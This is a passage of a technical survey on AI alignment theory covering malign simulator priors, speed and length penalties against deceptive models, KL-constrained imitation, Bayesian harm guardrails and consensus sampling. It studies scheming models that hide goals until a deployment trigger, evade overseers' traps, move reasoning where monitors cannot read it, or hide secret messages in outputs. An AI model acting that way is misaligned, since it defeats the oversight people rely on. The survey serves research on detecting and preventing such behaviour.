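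In the earlier example, the direct hypothesis had 400 bits of laws and a 300-bit bridge rule, for a total of 700. The simulator had 350 bits of laws and a 150-bit output channel, for a total of 500. Removing the bridge rule and the channel shrinks the simulator's lead from 200 bits to 50, and the odds in its favor fall from about 10^60 to about 10^15.

The result depends on the simulators' world. The table also includes Wei Dai's variant and Xu's guess that a world based on the Game of Life might need only 16 bytes (128 bits), including its output rule.

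| Simulators' world | Lead with bridge rules | Lead without them |
|---|---|---|
| 350 bits of laws, 150-bit channel | 200 bits | 50 bits |
| Our physics, with a trillion simulated copies | About 40 bits | 0 bits |
| Game of Life, 128 bits in all | 572 bits | At least 272 bits |

In Dai's variant, the whole lead came from the number of copies, which a physicalist agent ignores. In the Game of Life case, most of the lead comes from the simplicity of the simulators' laws, and removing bridge rules doesn't affect that part. Xu's range for the length of such a program went up to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), and at that length the simulators would be no threat.

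Kosoy and Appel claim that acausal attacks, their term for influence from simulators in other universes, remain possible, but that malign hypotheses are "not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis." By the arithmetic above, this holds only if the laws of our universe are nearly as short as any laws that can give rise to simulators. Universes with simpler laws may also need a long description of their starting state, but nobody knows the lengths involved.

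They expect a consensus learner to handle the remaining malign hypotheses. A 50-bit lead would let the learner's threshold α be about 2^(−50) instead of 2^(−200). In Kosoy's scheme with known limits on prior weight, the worst-case number of questions would fall from about 10^60 to about 10^15, which is still far more than people could answer. The lead is also about 20 bits more than the 30 or so that Christiano thought a method for handling uncertainty could tolerate.

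Simulators would also have to do more than write correct predictions on a channel, which is all the universal prior requires of them. Under physicalism, a world contains the agent only if something in it depends on the agent's program, so the simulators would have to run that program or at least make something depend on its output. If they ran it on too many different inputs, their world would lose most of its influence on the agent's choices.

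Kosoy hopes for a stronger result. A theorem by Robert Aumann shows that two people with the same prior cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge between them. Kosoy told Filan that the malign-prior problem is a failure of this kind of agreement. The AI has the same evidence as its user, seen from a different position, yet it concludes that it is in a simulation, and the user should not conclude this. They disagree because each Cartesian agent has a prior about its own observations, so their priors differ.

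Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree, since none of them privileges its own viewpoint. An AI could then be convinced that it was in a simulation only if its user had reason to believe the same, though both could be wrong. But if a hypothesis takes some mathematical fact for granted, the transform counts the corresponding computation as running, so agents who know different mathematics might disagree about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the agents might still come to agree, because each agent is part of the physical world, and when it learns a fact, its knowledge makes that fact physically present.

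### Whether an ordinary predictor could discover this

Kosoy and Appel argue that universal induction may fail to discover physicalism even if physicalism predicts well. Universal induction includes every computable hypothesis, but a physicalist hypothesis would have to contain the agent's source code. AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with universal induction, is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code to include. For a computable agent whose code can't be compressed below a million bits, the physicalist hypothesis would start with a penalty of roughly a million bits. A Cartesian agent can therefore be highly intelligent only if it gives physicalism a very small prior probability.

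Kosoy later described a way around this. If the agent has access to a computer that can run a short version of its code, a hypothesis can refer to what that computer runs instead of including the code, which may make it short enough to outweigh competing hypotheses. She told Filan that this could reduce some of the problems without changing the agent's design, although an agent that was physicalist from the start would still have advantages.

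It would also make the agent harder to analyze. The agent could settle on a hypothesis very different from the one its designers expected, and a calculation that assumed ordinary bridge rules would give the wrong weights. Physicalist reasoning that arises in this way is not guaranteed to be benign. Kosoy admitted that she and Appel were still somewhat confused about the matter.

### Why running more computations can never be bad

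The bridge transform can establish that a world runs a program, but not that it doesn't. When the screen shows 1, the transform permits the set {10, 11}, which leaves Q's output open. It also permits {10} and {11}, in which the world runs Q too. Kosoy and Appel defend this on the grounds that a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on Q.

Combined with the worst-case rule, this means that the agent's preferences about Q can affect its choices only if it wants Q to run. Suppose it loses 5 points if Q runs and nothing otherwise. The transform always allows for the possibility that Q is running, so the worst case is a loss of 5 whatever the agent does. If the agent instead loses 5 points when Q does not run, it can reduce the worst-case loss by making sure that Q runs.

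The resulting requirement, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that the agent's loss must never increase when the universe runs more computations. In the comments on their post, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green room. Suppose it loses 10 points if it experiences neither, 6 if only red and 3 if only green. If one copy experiences red and another green, the loss can be at most 3, however unpleasant red rooms are.

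For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must therefore be the worst outcome, and an extra copy of the agent can never make things worse. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to them. Humans seem to have different preferences, since most people can imagine a world worse than no world at all. A year after publication, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory. When a commenter asked how it could describe humans, given these preferences, she began by saying that she did not know.

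The 2021 post discusses several responses. Perhaps humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be. An apparent preference for death over suffering could also reflect some belief in an afterlife, since perhaps nobody can be certain that death is final. The theory might also be wrong, or perhaps its odd consequences should be accepted.

Kosoy and Appel also considered an AI that learned its user's preferences and then applied them under the monotonicity principle. It would choose badly between the end of everything and a future worse than that, but they argue that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those were the only options. The case of several users is more worrying, because the AI might create a separate world for each user, and Alice's world could contain things Bob regards as atrocities. The AI would not count those against the plan.

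The theory may also be vulnerable to simulators. In one version, the agent's loss is that of its best-off copy. Suppose a single universe contains both the real agent and a simulated copy with the same history so far. The simulators could promise the copy a very good outcome if it takes a particular action, and keep the promise. The copy's outcome would then determine the agent's loss, however badly the same action turned out for the real agent. Kosoy and Appel call this loss function "somewhat arbitrary," so a different one might avoid the problem.

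### Removing the monotonicity principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one. It goes as follows:

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions. These are the ones whose sets α cannot be enlarged any further, so they describe worlds that run as few programs as possible.
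3. Apply every function s to the computational universes, as in the original definition, and delete any weight that no longer fits its set α.
4. Fill in the averages and limits of the resulting contributions, and add every smaller contribution.

When the screen shows 1, the liberal transform allows {10, 11}, {10} and {11}, while the conservative one keeps only {10, 11}, so an agent using the conservative transform can conclude that Q isn't running. If it dislikes Q, it can act to keep Q from running. For instance, it could avoid simulating a person in distress, because the simulation would now count as a loss. Under the conservative transform, an agent still can't be certain of a program's output unless the world runs that program.

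In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal points, but expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. To see why, suppose the agent in the screen example discovers a second screen, which displays Q's output. Under the liberal transform, this rules out one of the possibilities the agent had allowed for, but under the conservative transform, the agent had concluded that Q wasn't running, which the more detailed view contradicts. Kosoy and Appel did not prove that this makes learning worse.

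Kosoy also uses monotonicity in her account of quantum mechanics. She told Filan that she had sketched a hypothesis in which every measurable quantity has a definite value. Each value separately follows the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis does not constrain the correlations between them. Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one in which the universe runs the fewest computations. She believed that this reproduces the ordinary predictions of quantum mechanics, but had written out only some simple cases in detail.

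### Computing the transform, and learning with it

The definition involves very large numbers of sets and functions. With two programs that each output one bit, there are 4 computational universes, 16 possible sets α and 256 functions s to test. With ten programs, there are 1,024 computational universes, about 10^308 sets and about 10^3,082 functions. An algorithm might avoid listing them all, but Kosoy and Appel did not know how hard the transform is to compute. Kosoy said in 2022 that how much computation infra-Bayesian agents need in general was also very much an open question.

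The theory defines an agent's intelligence as the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well. If one random policy in a million does at least as well, the agent scores about 20 bits. Kosoy and Appel expect that an agent can reach any finite score by reading its own source code and searching through all policies for a nearly optimal one. This would show that such agents exist, but nobody could run them, because two possible actions and only 100 possible histories already give about 10^30 policies to compare.

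A practical agent would also need a prior over physicalist hypotheses and a guarantee that it learns. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had neither a definite counterpart to the universal prior nor a regret bound. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on these problems because she had mostly worked on infra-Bayesian bandits. She and Appel suggested that an agent should be able to achieve low regret if some easily performed experiment would reveal the true hypothesis. Simulators would try to prevent this by making their world match the true one in every experiment the agent performs until they are ready to deceive it.

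## Speed pressure on trained models, from 2021

From 2021, several researchers asked whether pressure toward speed would make training less likely to produce a deceptive model. A penalty on computation is one of the few defenses in this debate that engineers could try now, because they can change how they train a neural network. By contrast, nobody can compute the bridge transform for a realistic world.

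Ordinary training puts almost no speed pressure on a neural network. The network sends each input through a fixed number of layers, which takes the same amount of computation whatever its parameters are. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce errors or increase reward, and it seems to favor simple functions among those that do equally well, but it does not reward finishing early. Speed matters only because the number of layers is limited, so a model that uses some of them to reason about deception has fewer left for its task.

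### Translating or imitating

In late 2021 Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra considered using a speed penalty to get honest answers from a trained network. Suppose a network predicts the world better than people can, and its designers train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the network knows. The reporter might translate the network's knowledge into answers, or it might imitate a human by working out what a person would believe. Both give the right answer to any question that people can check. The translator only has to look up what the network has already computed, while the imitator has to reproduce all of a person's reasoning, so a penalty on computation could favor the translator.

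Hubinger doubted this in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A strong enough speed penalty produces a table of memorized answers, so the prior must also reward simplicity, and the translator could be so much more complex than the imitator that the prior still favors the imitator. He saw the same difficulty in using a speed penalty to discourage deception. An honest model saves time because it doesn't have to work out why it should do well in training, but it may need a longer description, and nobody knows how much extra length the saved time would offset.

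### Speed and simplicity together

In April 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compared three designs for a network that searches for good actions.

| Design | What it stores | What it works out on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close stand-in for the training goal | How to achieve that goal |
| Simple deceiver | The simplest possible goal | That it should do well in training, what training rewards, and how to achieve that |
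| Fast deceiver | Both goals and a test for deployment | Whether it is still in training, then how to achieve the goal that applies |

The fast deceiver might test for deployment by checking its input for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Like the password check in a minimal circuit, this test only adds work, so the fast deceiver loses to the honest design under any mix of the two penalties. The simple deceiver is probably shorter than the honest design but slower, so which of them wins depends on how heavily length is penalized relative to time.

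The author argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider other candidates before it finds the right one. Chess software gives rough evidence of this, since matching a few years of better heuristics with computing power alone takes an exponential increase in power. But people wrote those programs, and nobody has measured how much computing power would make up for weaker heuristics in networks that learn to search.

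One commenter objected that a capable planner works out what people want in the course of planning, so the simple deceiver's extra step would take almost no time. The author replied with the example of a chatbot that is rewarded for friendly customer service. A model whose goal is to do whatever people seem to want infers that customers like politeness and acts politely. A model whose goal is to make paperclips must first work out that it can't make many yet and should please its overseers until it can, and then make the same inference about customers. The extra reasoning may be short, but it always takes some time.

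Another commenter thought the comparison relied on a general search routine into which a designer could insert any goal, and doubted that networks contain such a separate part. The author expected the argument to get stronger if goals consist of many heuristics, because these take up more space.

To apply the pressure, the author proposes giving the network a small number of passes per action and slowly adding more until it performs well. At the smallest sufficient number, the honest design has just enough time, but the simple deceiver doesn't, because it needs the honest design's method plus its own extra reasoning. The steps must be small enough to separate the two. If the honest design needs 38 passes and the deceiver 39, a schedule that adds five at a time first succeeds at 40, which is enough for both. As in Hubinger's reduction, a limit that suits the hardest inputs also leaves spare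 time on the easy ones.

A commenter suggested letting the network learn when to stop, by giving each pass a probability of being the last and weighting its output accordingly. The author suspected that later passes would produce larger outputs to compensate.

Memory across episodes weakens the argument further. A model that can keep conclusions from one episode to the next has to work out only once that it should do well in training, and afterward only has to look this up. The author therefore recommends avoiding such memory. The argument also doesn't cover one route to deception, in which a model acquires the wrong goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later hides the goal to protect it.

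### The lookup table

Another commenter was confident that a pure speed prior would not generalize at all, because the fastest program is a search tree that contains only the training data. The author agreed about the extreme case but argued that a limited computing budget forces a compromise. Given the same time, a Go program that reasons from the rules alone plays worse than one with good heuristics, and heuristics are a step toward a lookup table.

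Hubinger gives an example in which a milder speed preference goes wrong. A model has to learn how spheres bounce in a box, and in the training data each sphere collides only with its neighbors. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbors. With 100 spheres that have six neighbors each, the simplest program checks 4,950 pairs and the faster one checks 300. The faster program is right throughout training but fails once the spheres start to mix. A training set with plenty of mixing would prevent this, but the designer has to know in advance what to include.

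Lookup tables do best when only circuit depth is penalized, so a commenter on Hubinger's post suggested penalizing wire length as well. Signals take time to travel, so the number of entries they can reach grows at most with the cube of the time allowed. A lookup among a billion entries would then take about 1,000 units of time, compared with about 30 layers of selectors when only depth counts.

Hubinger also cites double descent, in which a network's test performance improves with size, then worsens, then improves again. Performance is worst near the smallest size that fits the training data perfectly, which is the size that a penalty on total computation would select. He adds that the problem may not arise for depth, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A commenter noted that the experiments mostly vary width, which hardly changes how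 long a network takes to run.

### Why the penalty does not reach an inner search

A trained network might search for a policy and then run it, like the circuit in Hubinger's reduction. A formula for the running time shows why a penalty on the whole network has so little effect on the policy it finds:

total time = n · (m + f + l) + f*

Here n is the number of candidates the search tries, m is the time to generate one, f the time to run it, l the time to score it, and f* the time to run the winner at the end. Suppose the search tries 10,000 candidates, each taking 1 unit to generate, 10 to run and 1 to score. The total is 120,010 units, and running the winner takes only 10 of them, less than 0.01%. If a different order of search finds a good enough policy 1% sooner, that policy can run 50 times as long and the network as a whole is still faster. Quick searches therefore favor policies that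 are easy to find, which probably means simple ones.

A penalty on the whole network might speed up everything inside it if training also adjusts the inner search, but it would put little pressure on a policy that accounts for less than 0.01% of the total.

In 2022 a project under Hubinger's mentorship looked for penalties that carry over to the inner search. It produced four main ideas, and none worked.

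**Matching the inner and outer trade-offs.** The project began with an inner search that, like FAST, runs many programs side by side and takes the first one that works. The ratio between how quickly it adds new programs and how long it runs the old ones determines how it trades program length against time. The hope was to find an outer trade-off under which the best search uses the same trade-off internally. But a small change in the ratio can greatly change the length of the search program, since 1/2 takes about 1 bit to write down and 49/100 takes about 12. A tiny change in the outer penalty can therefore make a very different search the best one, which makes it hard to prove that a stable trade-off exists. A strong speed penalty would also be unlikely to select such a blind search.

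**Circuits without sharing.** If each gate may send its output to only one place, the circuit is a tree, and its parts can't share work. In the smallest such circuit, each part must be the smallest possible for its own task, since a smaller part would make the whole circuit smaller. The size penalty on the whole circuit therefore seems to apply to each part too, although the argument is only a sketch. The drawback is that the circuit must recompute every intermediate result each time it needs it. If each of 20 stages uses the previous stage's result twice, an ordinary circuit computes the first result once, and a tree computes it about 500,000 times. Such circuits would probably generalize very badly.

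**A discount on testing.** The designers could give the network a tool that runs a candidate program on a fixed training set and returns its average score, and count the tool's computation at a discount. In the example above, even if the tool were free, the network would still use 10,000 units to generate candidates and 10 to run the winner. The penalty would then favor policies that are quick to generate, which are again the simple ones. A network might also get the discount for other computations by encoding them as candidate programs.

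The network could either answer directly or write a program to answer for it, and the speed penalty would apply only to the final program. If the network knows what input that program will receive, it can work out the answer itself without penalty and write a program that just prints it. But if it knows nothing about the input, it can't tailor the program to the problem.

Another proposal, from December 2022, would measure the final policy's running time indirectly. Trainers would repeatedly retrain copies of the network with tighter time limits until they found the point where the search had finished all but its last step. If the final policy takes a million steps, this requires about 21 extra training runs each time the trainers compute the penalty. The method also assumes that the copies search in the same order as the original, and nobody has tested it.

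Hubinger points out that simplicity has a similar problem, because the simplest search procedure doesn't necessarily look for the policies that are simplest by the same measure.

### Carlsmith's comparison

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighs speed against simplicity in trained models. He defines a schemer as a model that does well in training so that it can gain power later. He lists three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and other models don't. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, check often and accurately whether the time has come to act, and cover its tracks if it also sabotages its overseers' work in the meantime.

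Carlsmith thinks that deciding to scheme is easy but that checking for an opportunity may not be, especially if the overseers set traps. A schemer has to check enough to avoid the traps, but not so much that it performs worse at its task. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly stage fake opportunities.

A schemer, on the other hand, can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, which could save parameters. Carlsmith estimates that if a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each takes at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its overseers mean by it, so it saves only on the parameters that mark a concept as the goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out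 any of them, so at one parameter per bit the saving is about 50 parameters.

To estimate the effect of speed pressure on scheming, Carlsmith imagines a network that can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to scheme takes 10 steps, the schemer loses at least 0.1% of the computation it could have used for the task. He would find it strange if a saving of 0.0001% of the parameters, the larger of his two estimates, outweighed that loss.

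He concludes that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He holds this view tentatively, because both effects could be negligible next to the variation caused by other choices, such as when the developers stop training. The calculation also leaves out models that loop, models that reason about scheming in parallel with their task, and models that remember their decision. He adds that the extra reasoning might need parameters as well as time.

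The two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them requires an exchange rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. Under a Kt penalty, 0.1% more steps adds about 0.0014 bits, far less than the 50 bits the schemer saves. If the penalty is a fixed number of bits per step, the honest model is favored once that number exceeds 5. Under gradient descent, which uses neither rule, limited computation matters mainly through lost reward, which depends on how much the task needs the 10 missing steps.

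Developers could increase speed pressure by giving models less time or computing power, or by making them plan in text that people can read. Carlsmith notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. Hubinger thinks speed pressure is weakening as networks grow, because larger networks have more computation to spare and can use simpler, slower algorithms.

### Penalties on the length of reasoning

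Recent language models often write out their reasoning, at varying length, before they answer. Each token, a word or part of a word, requires another pass through the network, so longer reasoning takes more time. The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes penalizing length during reinforcement learning as a primary way to make reasoning more efficient.

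A common version, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − γ · (length), where γ is a small number, and gives a wrong answer nothing. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens gets 0.80. A model that used 100 more tokens to decide whether to deceive would get 0.79. Over many training examples, even this small difference might have some effect.

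Developers can't raise γ very far, because simple penalties of this kind often make models perform worse. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), which trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, found that accuracy collapses once answers become too short. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes a response only when it is longer than the median correct response to the same question, and puts most of the penalty on the steps it rates as least important. This comes closer to the kind of penalty the speed argument relies on, because deliberation about deceiving the trainers doesn't help solve a math problem.

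All four works concern efficiency and accuracy. No published experiment appears to train models under a penalty on depth, reasoning length or computation and then measure how often they deceive, so the speed argument remains untested in trained models. A direct test would take a training setup that already produces some deception, repeat it with penalties of different strengths, and compare how often the resulting models deceive. It would have to measure behavior as well as examine the written reasoning, because a penalty on tokens doesn't apply to computation inside each forward pass, and a model might move its deliberation there, where people can't read it.

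Two experiments from 2026 are less directly relevant because they vary how long already trained models reason. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis. Being honest meant losing something, such as a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models included versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They either answered immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

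Models that answered immediately preferred the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. If deception depended on extra thought, less reasoning should have made the models more honest. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Deceptive answers were much more likely to change when the experimenters reworded the question, sampled another answer or added noise inside the network, so by their explanation a longer chain of reasoning would give a deceptive answer more chances to change.

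The result suggests that a length penalty could make some models less honest. But the models were recommending an action to somebody else and had no hidden goal to protect. The experimenters also set the length of reasoning in the prompt, so training never selected for speed. The written reasoning can also reveal little about a deceptive recommendation. Another model, predicting the final recommendation from the reasoning, was right about 97% of the time for honest recommendations and about 53% of the time for deceptive ones, which is no better than chance.

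The other experiment tested deception in a game. Carlsmith remarks that in his experience the deceptive role in a game such as Werewolf is much harder than the honest one, because the player has to imagine how an honest player would reason while pursuing a different aim. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played an imposter who tries to kill the other players without being caught. It won 58% of its games at its original reasoning setting, but only 5 of 24 (21%) at the high setting, against opponents running on 12 different models. Its plans show that it kept putting off attacks until there were no witnesses, which gave the other players time to complete their missions. Extra reasoning made the model more cautious and less successful, much like Carlsmith's schemer that waits too long to act. But this was an exploratory test of one model, and the rules of the game had assigned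 it the deceptive role.

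## Asking for help under weaker assumptions, from 2022

The 2021 consensus imitator works only if the person's true policy has enough prior weight, and it can't do much better than the person it copies. Researchers have since applied its method, asking for help when plausible hypotheses disagree, to agents that pursue rewards. They have also looked for guarantees that don't depend on a prior.

### What a Bayesian imitator leaves open

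Developers usually train a language model first to predict human text and then, with reinforcement learning, to earn rewards. To keep reinforcement learning from producing strange behavior, they penalize the resulting agent for straying from the original text predictor, called the base policy. They usually measure the difference by the KL divergence, the average evidence an observer would gather that the agent, and not the base policy, was choosing the actions.

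Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that this restraint is weak when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator. Their imitator is universal induction, trained on the actions of trusted people. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take an event that has never happened and has a short description, such as the step counter reaching a trillion.
2. For every policy in the imitator's mixture, there is a twin that acts identically until the event and then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
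3. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward function and a threshold at which the search for a plan stops.
4. Until the event, each twin makes the same predictions as its original, so the data can't change the odds between them. When the event occurs, the twins have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. An agent that follows the plan from then on has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

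If Δ is 60 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the divergence averages 0.00006 bits per action. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The twins resemble malign hypotheses, but they don't have to contain inhabitants or outweigh the true hypothesis. An imitator on its own would almost never act on hypotheses with 2^(−60) of the weight. The danger comes from adding an optimizer, which looks for high-reward behavior that the imitator hasn't ruled out.

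In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B served as the base policy and wrote the student's lines. For each student reply, the agent earned a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive another model rated the reply's tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL divergence was limited to either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

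At 20 nats of divergence from the base policy, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after those the base policy itself was likely to continue the silence. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In conversations twice as long, the 20-nat agent gave an even larger share of empty replies, so a low average divergence per token offers little reassurance.

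The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent steering an imitator into silence, a simple behavior that the humans being imitated would rarely show. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward it earns, while the theorem concerns plans that are simple because a short program can find them by maximizing reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the consensus imitator as the base policy. As long as the true policy is plausible, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the trusted person would, so an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. Suppose the person would never wire money to a stranger, but an ordinary Bayesian imitator assigns this a probability of one in a million. An agent that is certain to wire the money then diverges from that imitator by about 20 bits. The consensus imitator assigns the action zero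 probability, so the divergence is infinite and no finite limit permits it.

The agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting, and this may keep its performance well below the best it could reach. Nobody knows how to approximate the consensus imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal.

### Bounding harm by the most cautious theory

A consensus learner can also act as a guardrail that checks another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories that each give the probability that a proposed action causes harm. The guardrail rejects the action if a sufficiently plausible theory puts that probability above a limit. The designer doesn't have to write down a safety rule, but needs data that carry information about harm.

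They propose two ways of choosing the theory. The first applies when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution:

1. Multiply each theory's current weight by the probability of harm it predicts.
2. Take the theory with the largest product, and use its probability of harm as the estimate.

After some number of observations, which the theorem does not specify, this estimate is never below the true risk. The second method allows the data to depend on everything that came before:

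1. Form the plausible set with a threshold α, as the consensus imitator does.
2. Use the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts.

This estimate is at least the true risk if the true theory stays in the set. As with the imitator, the chance that it drops out is at most α divided by the theory's prior weight.

Suppose the limit is 5% and three theories remain. The figures are invented.

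| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 1% | 0.0008 |
| C | 0.02 | 30% | 0.0060 |

The weighted average of the three predictions is 0.77%, so an ordinary Bayesian guardrail would allow the action. The first method selects C, estimates the risk at 30% and rejects the action. The second method's result depends on α. At α = 0.05, C is not in the plausible set, so the estimate is B's 1%. At α = 0.01, C is in the set and the guardrail rejects the action.

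Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. The arms' average payouts depended on one of 1,024 possible hidden rules, and the machine exploded if a single payout exceeded a threshold. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each guardrail. With α near zero, the second method rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the ordinary Bayesian guardrail. For a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires α below about 0.00001, which is at the cautious end of the range.

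Even a guardrail with access to the hidden rule often let the machine explode when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. The limit on each action has to be much lower than the overall risk users will accept.

Excessive caution is the main open problem. A theory may wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm. If the guardrail then rejects the action, nobody observes its outcome, so the theory can survive indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior. They also note that a theory that explains all the evidence will usually be too large to compute with, and hope for bounds that need only partial explanations.

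### Similar situations instead of a prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the prior with an assumption about similarity. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities across all rounds is the agent's chance of survival, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

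The assumption, called local generalization, is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the right action there. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. In their construction, a situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and that L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. On average, each wrong guess has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, but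 the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is not too rich. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite VC dimension and that the situations are drawn with some randomness, so that an adversary can't pick each one exactly. The algorithm has three parts:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, all with equal weight.
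2. In a random fraction of rounds, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and look for a past situation in which the mentor took the action it proposes. If the nearest one is too far away, ask. Otherwise, take the action.

The second part keeps mistakes rare, and the third limits the loss from each one. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero.

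The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help and the limit on its regret both go to zero very slowly when many numbers are needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, with one number per situation and the unspecified constants set to 1, the agent asks in about 10% of rounds and the regret is at most 0.14. With ten numbers, it asks in about 72% of rounds and the limit on regret exceeds 7, which is uninformative because regret here is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1.

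Computation is also an obstacle. For a class of VC dimension 10, the list in the one-number case can contain about 10^56 policies, and the algorithm has to update all of them. The class of all programs has infinite VC dimension, so the theorem doesn't cover universal induction.

### Several models and no learning

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use neither a prior nor a mentor. They start with k finished models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. Their motivation is that some dangers are provably undetectable in an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. A model that hides a message, however, gives its own output a much higher probability than ordinary models do. The algorithm, called consensus sampling, compares these probabilities:

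1. Choose one of the k models at random and let it produce a candidate answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k values.
4. If the candidate fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose three models answer a request for code, and s is 2. Models A and B are safe, and C usually plants a hidden flaw. The figures are invented.

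| Answer | A | B | C | Mean of two lowest | Mean of all | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, version 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.347 | 63% |
| Sound, version 2 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.347 | 63% |
| Flawed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 3% |

The chance that a round produces a given answer is the mean of the two lowest values, so each round yields a sound answer 44% of the time, the flawed one 1% of the time, and no answer the other 55%. With R = 5, the algorithm abstains about 5% of the time and returns the flawed answer about 2% of the time. Picking a model at random would return the flawed answer 31% of the time.

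In general, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, so in this example it is at most 5 × 1% = 5%. This bound holds for every definition of "unsafe". Kalai and colleagues also prove that any method that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk, where the worst case is taken over all choices of s safe models.

The chance of abstaining shrinks exponentially as R grows if most of the models are safe and they often give similar probabilities to the same answers. If the safe models rarely agree, the algorithm almost always abstains. Models naturally agree on yes-or-no questions, but their probabilities for long texts can overlap very little, even if they were trained by the same method. One proposed remedy is to have a small, less capable model that people trust write all the answers, with large models supplying only hints and final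 checks. This might limit the quality of the answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with the image model Janus-Pro-7B on 30 prompts. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and therefore overlapped completely. For that case the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which is consistent with the results.

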